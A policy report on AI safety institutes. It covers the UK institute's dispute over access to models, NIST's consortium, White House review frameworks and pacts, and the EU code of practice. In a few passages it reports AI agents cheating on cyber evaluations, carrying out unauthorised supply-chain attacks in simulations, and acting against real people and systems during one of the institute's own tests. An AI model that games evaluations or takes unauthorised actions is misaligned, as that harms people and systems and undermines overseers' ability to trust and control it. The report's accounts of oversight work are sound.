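The interruption lasted about two and a half weeks, judging by the dates of the reports. The White House had only made a request, yet two of the institute's most important partners reportedly complied. The institute therefore needs the goodwill of a company's home government as well as that of the company. Anthropic's first refusal came before the reported request, so pressure from Washington may not explain it. The institute regained access because officials in Washington changed their position, while its legal powers stayed the same.

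When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download and test it without the developer's cooperation. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. The British institute also tested two other open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them roughly level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. Institutes can continue such tests during a diplomatic dispute, but the tests usually come after release and do not cover the most capable systems.

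### From testing models to proposing standards

The day after the reported reversal, the AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a paper on how developers should work. The institute presented it as part of the commitment Burnham had made at the UN. The paper argued that AI had advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, and that some dangers now arise during development, before anyone has decided to release a model. The institute wanted to help establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards.

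It also wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. That probably made the paper easier for companies to accept while access was still a sensitive subject. It also means a company faces no formal penalty for ignoring the advice.

OpenAI had already used stronger wording. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed that structured safety documents "should be required" before any frontier training run using reinforcement learning continues. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial and reward. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The institute's paper cannot have prompted these guidelines, because it came out two weeks later. The institute could have influenced them over a longer period, since it had announced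 work on safety cases in August 2024 and published a template that November. Publishing first also gives a company a good chance of shaping the standard by which others will judge it.

The institute also wrote to Burnham on 29 November, in a letter signed by its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes their warning that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They added that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques could keep more capable systems safe. They also described how far companies already use AI to develop AI. OpenAI, for instance, had valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

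Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, and it appeared on 30 November, the day he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of House of Commons committees. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called for international agreement on four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
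- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes to turn the talks into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency. The institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. It had not published them by early December 2026, though Burnham had announced them only days before.

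Of the four guardrails, the one on independent checks is closest to the institute's own work. None of the four settles the questions exposed by the autumn dispute: who chooses the experts, which version of a model they see and what happens if a company refuses. Any answer would also need the agreement of countries that host developers. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can use the G20 presidency to lead, but needs the United States and China on board.

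Britain has meanwhile worked with willing partners. On 13 October, the British and Canadian governments announced in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) that their institutes would share information on risks, work together on technical standards, and explore coordinated tests and staff exchanges. The partnership can spread good methods, but Canada cannot supply the early access to American models that Britain nearly lost.

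### Has the institute come too close to the companies?

The worry about capture starts with the institute's need for access to models. If a harsh report might lead a company to withhold its next model, the institute's staff have a reason to soften the report, and nobody outside would see what they removed. Many test results are ambiguous, so staff could soften a report without acting in bad faith, just by giving the company the benefit of the doubt each time.

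People also move between government and the developers. The institute's early recruits included leaders from DeepMind, and Sunak, who founded the institute, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. In the *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the committee that reviewed the appointment noted that he had been the driving force behind the 2023 safety summit and had made numerous decisions affecting the AI sector. Sunak did not write the institute's test reports, so his appointment is little evidence about the quality of its work, but it does show officials that a good relationship with a developer can lead to a job.

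The institute relies on companies for information as well as models. In their letter to Burnham, the directors used OpenAI's own valuation of its agents' work. Burnham based his warning of 30 November on conversations with the institute and with the heads of AI companies. These two sources may agree because both are right, but they are not fully independent.

Some critics worry more about the security services than about industry. When the UK institute changed its name in February 2025, the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected to the UK body's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* argued that the government was turning towards military and security uses of frontier AI just as the companies were offering their models for that work. A government that wants to buy a model may be less willing to hear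 that the model is unsafe.

The institute's published work is its best evidence that it is not anxious to please developers. In July 2026 it reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It published that finding only days after news of the White House request, when it could have found a reason to wait.

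The institute's defenders can also argue that it needs the movement of staff to be competent. Few people know how to bring out a frontier model's hidden abilities, and most of them learned at a small number of companies. An institute that refused to hire them would be more independent but easier to fool. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the UK institute with keeping Britain in touch with developments in the United States and China, but describes its path as "delicate" as calls for regulation grow.

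The institute publishes findings that embarrass its partners, so it is hard to argue that it simply withholds criticism of them. Its critical reports are weaker evidence about what it leaves out. A report that a model misbehaves in a simulation also harms a company less than public advice to delay a launch would, and the institute is not responsible for release decisions.

### An incident in the institute's own tests

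In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its own routine cyber evaluations. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents had been given internet access to mirror the tools of a real attacker, and that in a small number of runs they used it against real systems.

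The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised that, before restarting them, it would control internet access more tightly, monitor tests as they ran, and rethink the design of the tests and the environments they ran in. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence body, helped with the work. By 1 October the institute said it had made these changes and could resume most of its testing, though more work remained.

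On 23 October, less than two weeks after the access dispute reportedly ended, the institute published an investigation into why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack. Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model.

The institute did fairly well by the standard it applies to others. It disclosed a serious failure, stopped the dangerous work and explained what it had changed. The disclosure also hurt the institute because, only weeks before the dispute began, it gave developers an argument for withholding unreleased models. But the institute investigated itself and chose what to publish, and it argues for outside testing of developers on the grounds that a company's own account is not enough.

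### Should the institute have a legal right to test?

The autumn dispute strengthened the case for a law giving the institute a right of access to models, which the EU's AI Office already has. Such a right would make it harder for a company to withdraw quietly, or for a foreign government to stop a test with a private request. It would also treat developers equally, since at present a company that opens its models to the institute bears delays and risks that a less cooperative rival avoids. It could also protect the institute's independence, because staff could write more freely about a test if they didn't need the company's invitation to run another.

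A law could also apply earlier in a model's life. Pre-deployment testing depends on a planned release, but the institute's October paper concerns risks that arise during development. A company that uses a powerful model only internally may never reach the point where it would ordinarily invite testers in.

The British government had resisted giving the institute binding powers. In October 2025, Baroness Lloyd said in a parliamentary answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. That approach suits a hospital's diagnostic tool better than a general-purpose model that could help someone mount a cyberattack, because no single regulator covers all the general-purpose model's uses. In November 2026, Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help.

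A further, practical objection is that the most useful parts of a test are hard to compel. A court can order a company to provide a login, but it would struggle to make engineers explain, promptly and candidly, how to get the best performance from a model or where they suspect its safeguards are weak. If a legal right brought lawyers into every exchange, the institute might get access to more models but learn less about each one. However, regulators in other industries combine legal powers with frank technical talks, and the voluntary talks did not prevent the refusals of September 2026.

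The harder problem is that Britain has limited power over OpenAI and Anthropic, which are American companies. It could fine them or restrict their sales in Britain, but it could not easily seize a model held on American servers. If the White House forbade what British law required, a company would have to choose which to obey, and it might release the model later in Britain or not at all. British users would then go without the model, and the institute would still not have tested it.

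A narrower law would avoid some of these difficulties. It could require companies that sell frontier models in Britain to give notice of a new model, provide a version without safeguards and allow a fixed period for testing, while leaving the technical conversations voluntary. Even this law would be more effective if several countries with large markets imposed the same duty, since a company can delay a launch in one country more easily than in ten.

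## The American consortium of 280 organisations

UK AISI works with developers one at a time. Its American counterpart has also done this, but it began with the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a standing group for hundreds of organisations. NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute, announced the consortium on 2 November 2023 and launched it on 8 February 2024 with more than 200 members, which later grew to more than 280. The first membership list, issued by NIST (2024) for the launch, includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, as well as banks, hospitals, universities, civil rights groups, a seed company and the New York Public Library.

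The consortium grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, which gave NIST several tasks, including writing guidance on generative AI, on labelling AI-made content and on testing for harmful capabilities. NIST (2023) expected to rely heavily on industry and other outsiders for this work, and wanted to use the consortium both as a "convening space for an informed dialogue" and to carry out shared research projects.

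### Joining by contract

Organisations applied by sending NIST a letter of interest. The founding notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), required each letter to state the role the applicant wanted, the expertise it would bring, and the products, data or other technical means it would use. NIST promised to select from the complete letters, first come, first served. It received more than 600 letters by the deadline of 15 January 2024, so fewer than half led to membership.

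Each accepted organisation then signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract that American federal laboratories use for research with outside partners. Each side contributes staff, equipment or data, and the government cannot pay the partner for its contribution. The contract also settles who owns any intellectual property. NIST offered the consortium's template only to qualifying applicants, so readers of the public notice could not see the terms.

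The US institute also uses CRADAs outside the consortium. In slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed CRADAs and similar agreements that give the institute private benchmarks and proprietary data. The partners include METR, the data company Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University. The institute's privileged access to developers' models comes from separate agreements with individual companies.

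NIST expected consortium members to contribute some combination of technical expertise, models or data, infrastructure, and meeting space, so a developer could probably take part by sending staff without giving anyone access to its models. NIST's announcements of the working groups do not name their chairs.

The founding notice promised "open and transparent" work. At the launch, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Press Briefing*, the agency's director, Laurie Locascio, said that working this way helped get NIST's guidance widely used. The list of members and the general aims were public, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* (2026) reported that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, and that the group's activities had been unclear.

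### What members produced in 2024

During 2024 the members worked with NIST's scientists in five areas: generative AI risk management, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and model safety and security. They first met in person that December at the University of Maryland, ten months after the launch. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* dates the meeting to 7 December, but BABL AI, a member that audits AI systems, dates it to 3 December. BABL AI describes the event as members-only, with the option to join remotely.

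Members presented three pieces of work there. One was a template for organisations to report voluntarily how they manage the risks of generative AI. Another set out ways to improve tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, covering the model's abilities, the threats to consider and the evaluation methods. The last assessed how hard it is to protect models that companies offer as an online service from deliberate misuse.

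NIST's account of the meeting does not name any company that had used the template or changed a safeguard as a result, and most of the work was not far enough along for anyone to adopt.

### Did the members change NIST's guidance?

NIST also asks the public to comment on its drafts, and consortium members can do this like anyone else. Crediting the consortium with a change in a document therefore requires evidence that the change came from the consortium's own work. Such evidence is hard to find, as two documents from 2024 and 2025 illustrate.

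The first is the Generative AI Profile, which applies NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk to systems that produce text, images and other content. A timeline from NIST (2024) shows that the agency opened a public working group on generative AI in June 2023, eight months before it announced the consortium's members, and released a draft of the profile for public comment in April 2024. The consortium therefore came late to the drafting. Its one visible contribution is the reporting template, which helps organisations use the profile but did not alter it. Individual members may well have influenced the text through the working group or their comments, but they could have done so without the consortium.

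The second document, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, is a better test because the US institute wrote both drafts, published in July 2024 and January 2025, while the consortium was active. According to the official notice, which FR Tracker reproduces, the institute made the changes in response to public comment and added two appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse.

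Groups that were not members saw their suggestions in the new draft. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes that matched the center's earlier feedback, such as more detail on timing across a model's life. The AI Alliance, which is less of an outsider because consortium members IBM and Meta launched it, said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

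Members also submitted public comments. The SIIA, a software trade association, asked the institute to label a practice "aspirational" where nobody could yet give technical guidance on it. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, described itself as an active consortium member in the first paragraph of its comments on the second draft. Both groups thought public comments were worth submitting, even if membership also gave them a private way to change the text.

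The consortium's most likely contribution is the appendix on chemical and biological misuse. Members had presented research on that subject only about six weeks before the draft appeared. But the official notice does not credit them, and the institute had its own specialists, so the timing only suggests that the consortium contributed. There is much stronger evidence that NIST listened to public comments.

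### From January 2025 to May 2026

In December 2024, NIST expected to accept applications from new members during 2025. In January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked the Biden order that the consortium was meant to help carry out. NIST still described the consortium as closed to new applications in an FAQ last updated in June 2025, and it reopened in May 2026.

By March 2025, NIST had begun to change how it described the consortium. Its account of the December meeting had called the group a bridge between industry, academia, "civil society" and the government on "AI safety research". *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*, a NIST web page updated that March, replaced "civil society" with "nonprofits" and dropped "safety" from the phrase "AI safety research".

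Some work continued, including a NIST workshop on how to classify the tools used by AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* covers the same subject and is the clearest evidence of the consortium's work in this period.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to convene the consortium, now to develop a measurement science that would promote AI development. Eight months later, NIST's slides still listed a "re-envisioned" consortium among its future tasks. The slides also put the number of organisations under the consortium's CRADA at more than 290, so the contracts were still in place, though there was little sign of activity.

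NIST's official notice of 29 May 2026 called the consortium's research activities "ongoing", but in its *AI Consortium FAQs*, published two months later, NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August. The second description fits the public record better. Most of the consortium seems to have been dormant for about sixteen months, while a few members and NIST staff kept working on particular topics.

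During the same months, the US institute evaluated Chinese models and published research on how AI agents cheat in tests. It also asked the public for information on the security of agents. Respondents did not have to sign a contract, and the institute received about 400 submissions, more than the number of members the consortium ever had.

### A new name and six task groups

On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the body the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment to their CRADA. NIST said the consortium would now concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. Its work, divided among six task groups, would include investing in science that uses AI and promoting American AI technology.

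| Task group | Planned work |
|---|---|
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Write "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST will pass to private standards bodies |
| Annotation for AI risks and validity | Support a toolkit for assessing the risks and effects of AI |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | Identify and rank the gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation |
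| Bias effects and limitations of generative AI | Work with IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, on misinformation, leaks, faulty reasoning and attacks |
| Documentation cards | Produce standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Chemical and biological security | Share methods of measurement and evaluation relevant to these fields |

NIST describes only the chemical and biological group as a restart of an earlier one. The testing and documentation groups cover subjects on which NIST had already published outlines of zero drafts of standards in its own pilot project, so the consortium will deserve only part of the credit if those standards appear. No group is devoted to red-teaming or synthetic content, two of the original five areas.

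The change of purpose shows most clearly in the skills NIST asks for. In 2023 its list included AI safety, fairness, red-teaming, and "trustworthy" and "responsible" AI. None of these is on the list in NIST's current invitation to join, updated on 20 October 2026, though security vulnerabilities and explainability are. The invitation also replaces "AI" with "super intelligence" almost throughout, matching the US institute's new name. The consortium's stated aim, which in 2024 was to help make AI "safe and trustworthy", is now to develop techniques and metrics "to promote the development of super intelligence".

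By early December 2026, four months after the planned restart, neither NIST nor the press appeared to have reported a meeting or a result from the six groups. That is not a long time, given that the consortium took ten months to hold its first in-person meeting. Its membership has shrunk, however, from more than 280 organisations to about 190 entries, a few of them duplicates, on the list that NIST updated on 20 October. NIST gives no reason, but some members may have declined to sign the amendment or not got round to it.

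Organisations that were on the first list in 2024 but are missing from the October list include the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the research institute Data & Society, the Latino civil rights group UnidosUS, the AFL-CIO trade unions' technology institute, and Hugging Face. Civil society groups that remain include the Center for Democracy & Technology, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Queer in AI, and the Future of Life Institute and the World Privacy Forum were added after the first list. xAI, which was also absent at the launch, is now a member under the name SpaceXAI.

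### Breadth and its price

The argument for such a large group is that developers, deployers and researchers, who rarely work on the same problem, can pool what they know. Members can also debate one another and run tests together, which they could not do by each sending NIST a public comment. *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST's AI Safety Institute* (Werner, 2024) reports that Blili-Hamelin valued the consortium as a "persistent space" where outside organisations could advance the science of evaluation.

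Other members were just as positive, but most of their published statements date from the launch, before there was any work to judge. In NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, called it "a great step towards empirical risk-mitigation and analysis". Civic Hacker, a small software company, hoped for a critical look at how the public could use AI in ways that respect all communities, and offered staff, software, prototypes and memos. UnidosUS argued on joining that technology is only as fair as the rules that guide it. The early doubts came from outside the consortium. VentureBeat reported at the launch that NIST had disclosed few details of how the institute would work or who would pay for it, and that members of both parties on a House committee had complained about the agency's lack of transparency.

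Equal membership does not give organisations equal influence. Amazon can assign several engineers to a task group for a year, while a charity with five employees may struggle to spare one for an afternoon, and the CRADA provides no funding. NIST also requires each organisation to name in its CRADA everyone who contributes, even informally or for a short time, which is much harder for a group that relies on volunteers than for a large company with lawyers. On launch day, the commerce secretary held a discussion with some of the members. The Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo’s AI Roundtable* lists nine organisations that attended, seven of them companies.

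The consortium's size probably slowed it down, since NIST had to sign contracts with hundreds of organisations before they could work together. But size does not explain the long pause, which began with a change of president. NIST decides what the groups study, and under its current invitation, activities may change with the government's priorities. UK AISI also changed its name and emphasis in 2025, but it had its own staff and a testing programme to continue. The consortium relied mostly on its members' spare time, and they had little reason to give it until NIST told them what the work was for.

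Outsiders may now find it harder to learn whether the revived consortium is useful. NIST gives the complete list of activities only to members, and the amended CRADA limits what members may say publicly about the consortium to one approved statement. They may repost NIST's announcements, but NIST wants to review and clear external pieces such as op-eds before publication. These limits go much further than a confidentiality rule for shared data, which would be easy to defend because companies will not contribute sensitive material without one. They restrict civil society groups the most, because public criticism is a large part of what those groups do. A member that thinks its task group is achieving nothing, or that one company dominates it, has no approved way to tell the public.

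## Direct talks between the US government and developers

In August 2024, four months before the consortium first met in person, the US institute reached agreements with two consortium members, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and to work with it on ways to measure and reduce the risks. The institute planned to suggest ways to make the models safer. NIST announced the agreements but did not publish them, so outsiders cannot see how early a company must hand over a model or how much the institute may say about it afterwards.

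A company that deals with the institute can also reach specialists elsewhere in government. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a taskforce that the institute has chaired since November 2024. Its first members, which included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, ten national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health, were to develop tests and assess national security risks together. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

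From June 2025 the institute, by then called CAISI, was industry's main contact in the federal government. In May 2026 it announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but the White House had already begun to deal with developers directly.

### From the institute to the White House

Around April 2026, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited two White House officials to help run the institute: Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters reported this, citing The Information, whose source was a senior Commerce Department official. The same month, the government hired a director for the institute and fired him within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. His successor resigned after a few months.

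On 2 June President Trump signed an order on frontier models with advanced hacking abilities. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) traces the government's concern to Anthropic's Mythos. Federal agencies had 60 days to produce a classified test to decide which models the policy covered and a voluntary framework for early access, according to Gao's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026). Under the framework, developers would give the government and selected "trusted partners" up to 30 days' access before a public release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch.

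The order gave the Commerce Department, the institute's parent, a minor role. The Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security led the design of the classified test and consulted three bodies, including Commerce.

The administration intervened before the framework was in place. In mid-June the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued an order that forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, and officials had to approve each partner.

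In July, CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies had previously chosen these early users themselves, through the programmes Project Glasswing and Daybreak, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called the new arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

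### The unpublished framework

An official said on 3 August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day, representatives of more than ten American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, went to the White House to review it with Cairncross's office. They were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, Gao reports, so the framework may not have been final. Trump's advisers told the representatives that the government would not test open-weight models, which anyone can download, in this round.

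The White House would not say what was in its framework for testing AI models, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Several groups tried to obtain the framework. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House for the criteria it used to assess models and the basis for its restrictions on Anthropic. The non-profit Protect Democracy then sued federal agencies over the secrecy, as Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. It soon received 132 pages of records, but officials had blacked out nearly everything except the names of some of those involved, according to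 Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

More than 25 organisations from the political left and right also wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. The Center for Democracy & Technology, one of the two groups leading them, had commented on NIST's draft guidance but had no draft of the framework to comment on.

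The government has reasonable grounds for some secrecy. If it published its test questions, developers could train their models to pass, and a detailed list of dangerous hacking skills might help attackers. UK AISI keeps its questions private too. But these reasons do not apply to the procedure, such as who decides that a model needs review, how long the review can last and what a company can do if it disagrees.

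### The pact of 29 September

The next agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, was much more public. On 29 September Trump had lunch behind closed doors with the technology executives who signed it, then took questions with them on the White House driveway for about half an hour. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump and six executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

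The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give the responsible staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems. Each company is to hire an independent auditor to assess whether these controls work, and a committee of its board is to review the reports of internal and external auditors.

The pact addresses a gap, because audit and internal oversight were among the weakest parts of the safety policies that companies published after the Seoul summit. Unlike the Seoul pledges, its reported terms include no threshold for intolerable risk and no promise to stop if one is crossed.

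There is also little to make the companies keep their commitments. Trump called the pact "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). An auditor who wants to be hired again could therefore be lenient without anyone noticing. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort, but he named no members, and by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

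| Arrangement | Government side | Developers | What companies do | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements, from August 2024 | The US institute | OpenAI and Anthropic, later Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Give access to new models and do joint research | Announcements and some test results |
| Testing framework, August 2026 | National cyber director's office, with other agencies | More than ten companies reviewed it | Give up to 30 days' access before release | The outline in the June order |
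| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | The president | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Keep internal controls, hire an auditor, set up a board committee | The text of the pact |

### What is left for the institute

In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responsible for coordinating federal efforts to keep the American lead in AI. Trump also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Before that, developers had faced several authorities. In August, Gao noted, no single department or official was in charge of AI oversight, and Cairncross, Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, shared the leading role.

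The institute still helps test models before deployment, but its senior staff may soon work for the White House. The administration reportedly planned to move three officials there to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed that the move was needed. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the institute's officials to report informally to one of its own offices.

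The institute is in a weak position to resist. ABC News reports that its budget is still $10 million a year and that it has no permanent head, so the director of NIST fills in. It has also stopped publishing its assessments of models, though NIST still issues draft guidance in its name. Members of Congress began asking about the missing assessments in August.

Critics of the new arrangement fear that officials could alter or mute the institute's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think working closer to the president could bring the institute more influence, and perhaps more money. OpenAI, one of the companies it tests, has asked policymakers to give the institute more funding and support.

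Some of the damage came before the reported October move. The institute lost its director in April and had stopped publishing by August, while it was still formally inside the Commerce Department. Kratsios and Cairncross had been invited several months earlier to co-manage it, but no public evidence shows that they caused it to stop publishing.

### Which releases changed

The best evidence that the older, technical channel worked comes from OpenAI. In September 2025 the company said that the institute had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. This is the company's own account, but it is specific about the product, the flaws and the fix. Similarly, Anthropic redesigned its safeguards after British and American tests.

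The White House had a larger and more visible effect in June 2026. Anthropic would very likely not have withdrawn two of its best models without the government's order, and OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to. These are two of the clearest recorded cases of a government changing what a developer did.

These cases are weaker evidence about the value of talks. Anthropic was responding to an export-control order, which the government could have issued without any voluntary framework. OpenAI received only a request, but it came within weeks of that order. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the result a "soft compliance system". She argues that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly complied with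 a later request to withhold new models from Britain, which fits that description.

The June interventions also changed who could use the models, which is different from making the models safer. Restricting a model with strong hacking skills may well reduce the risk of an attack, but it can also keep the model from people who would use it to find and fix weaknesses. The administration has not published the evidence it weighed, so outsiders cannot judge whether the restrictions were too strict or too loose.

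It is harder to find a release that changed because of the August framework. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September, but Rugaber and colleagues describe this as the company's own decision over safety concerns. The halt also came a day before the pact. The pact has probably added little so far, because the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had previously committed to them. It could still matter if it leads a company such as xAI or Meta to hire an auditor it would not otherwise have hired.

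### Speed and scrutiny

Direct talks have advantages. The administration went from an order to a framework in about two months, much less time than NIST's consortium took to start. Chief executives can also commit their companies on the spot, which the engineers and policy staff who attend technical workshops usually cannot do. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thinks the pact balances regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including on model safety.

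The president's involvement gives the talks more weight, but it can lead to either tighter or looser control of AI. In June the administration forced two models offline. On the day of the pact, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology and rejected calls for guardrails. Developers that take part in the talks can respond more easily when the White House changes its position, but smaller companies mostly don't take part.

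Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its preview of the AI review framework. A large developer that has read the rules can plan its releases around them, while a start-up has to guess what they require. The exemption for open-weight models limits the harm for now, but it also left the people who build those models with little say in a policy that may later apply to them.

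Independent researchers and the public had even less influence. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump used the lunch, held five weeks before the midterm elections, to defend the rapid construction of data centres. Some of the executives who attended had other business with him. Brockman and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee. This does not prove that donations bought gentle terms, but there are no minutes that people who suspect so could check.

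Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in Protect Democracy's case, argues that secret criteria known only to a few powerful people are "fertile ground for corruption" and make avoidable mistakes more likely. The second point applies even if everyone involved is honest, because outside experts cannot correct a bad test they have never seen.

The secrecy of these talks is a more serious fault than the small number of companies invited. An administration could decide quickly with a handful of companies and afterwards publish its procedure, its reasons and a summary of each review. Publishing these would barely slow its decisions, and it would let excluded developers, foreign institutes and researchers object before the next one.

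### Proposals to replace talks with duties

Three proposals before Congress would make some of this compulsory. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards.

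The developers disagree about how far such duties should go. According to Gao, Anthropic wants mandatory testing and would let the government block high-risk releases. Google prefers voluntary audits, which an industry-backed body would verify under federal supervision. The September pact says its steps might become law, but Trump still opposes federal legislation. None of the three proposals had passed by early December 2026.

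## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU has already turned developers' promises into legal duties, a step Congress is still debating. The AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document them and to have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of models with "systemic risk" (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models) must also test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

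The Act covers these extra duties in only a few lines and does not specify how much testing is enough. It therefore calls for a code of practice to supply the detail, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and the others must show this another way.

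### Nine months of drafting

The EU AI Office organised the drafting but did not write the text. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the office invited participants in July 2024, and nearly 1,000 joined the first meeting, held online on 30 September. They included developers, firms that build on their models, copyright holders, civil society groups and academics. Public bodies from around the world that assess AI risks could attend as observers.

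The office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three dealt only with systemic risk: how to assess it, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should organise themselves to manage it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chaired the technical group, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on company governance.

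The chairs wrote the drafts, participants commented, and the chairs decided what to change. The process was formally a consultation but in practice also a negotiation, because the code would be of little use if the largest developers refused to sign it.

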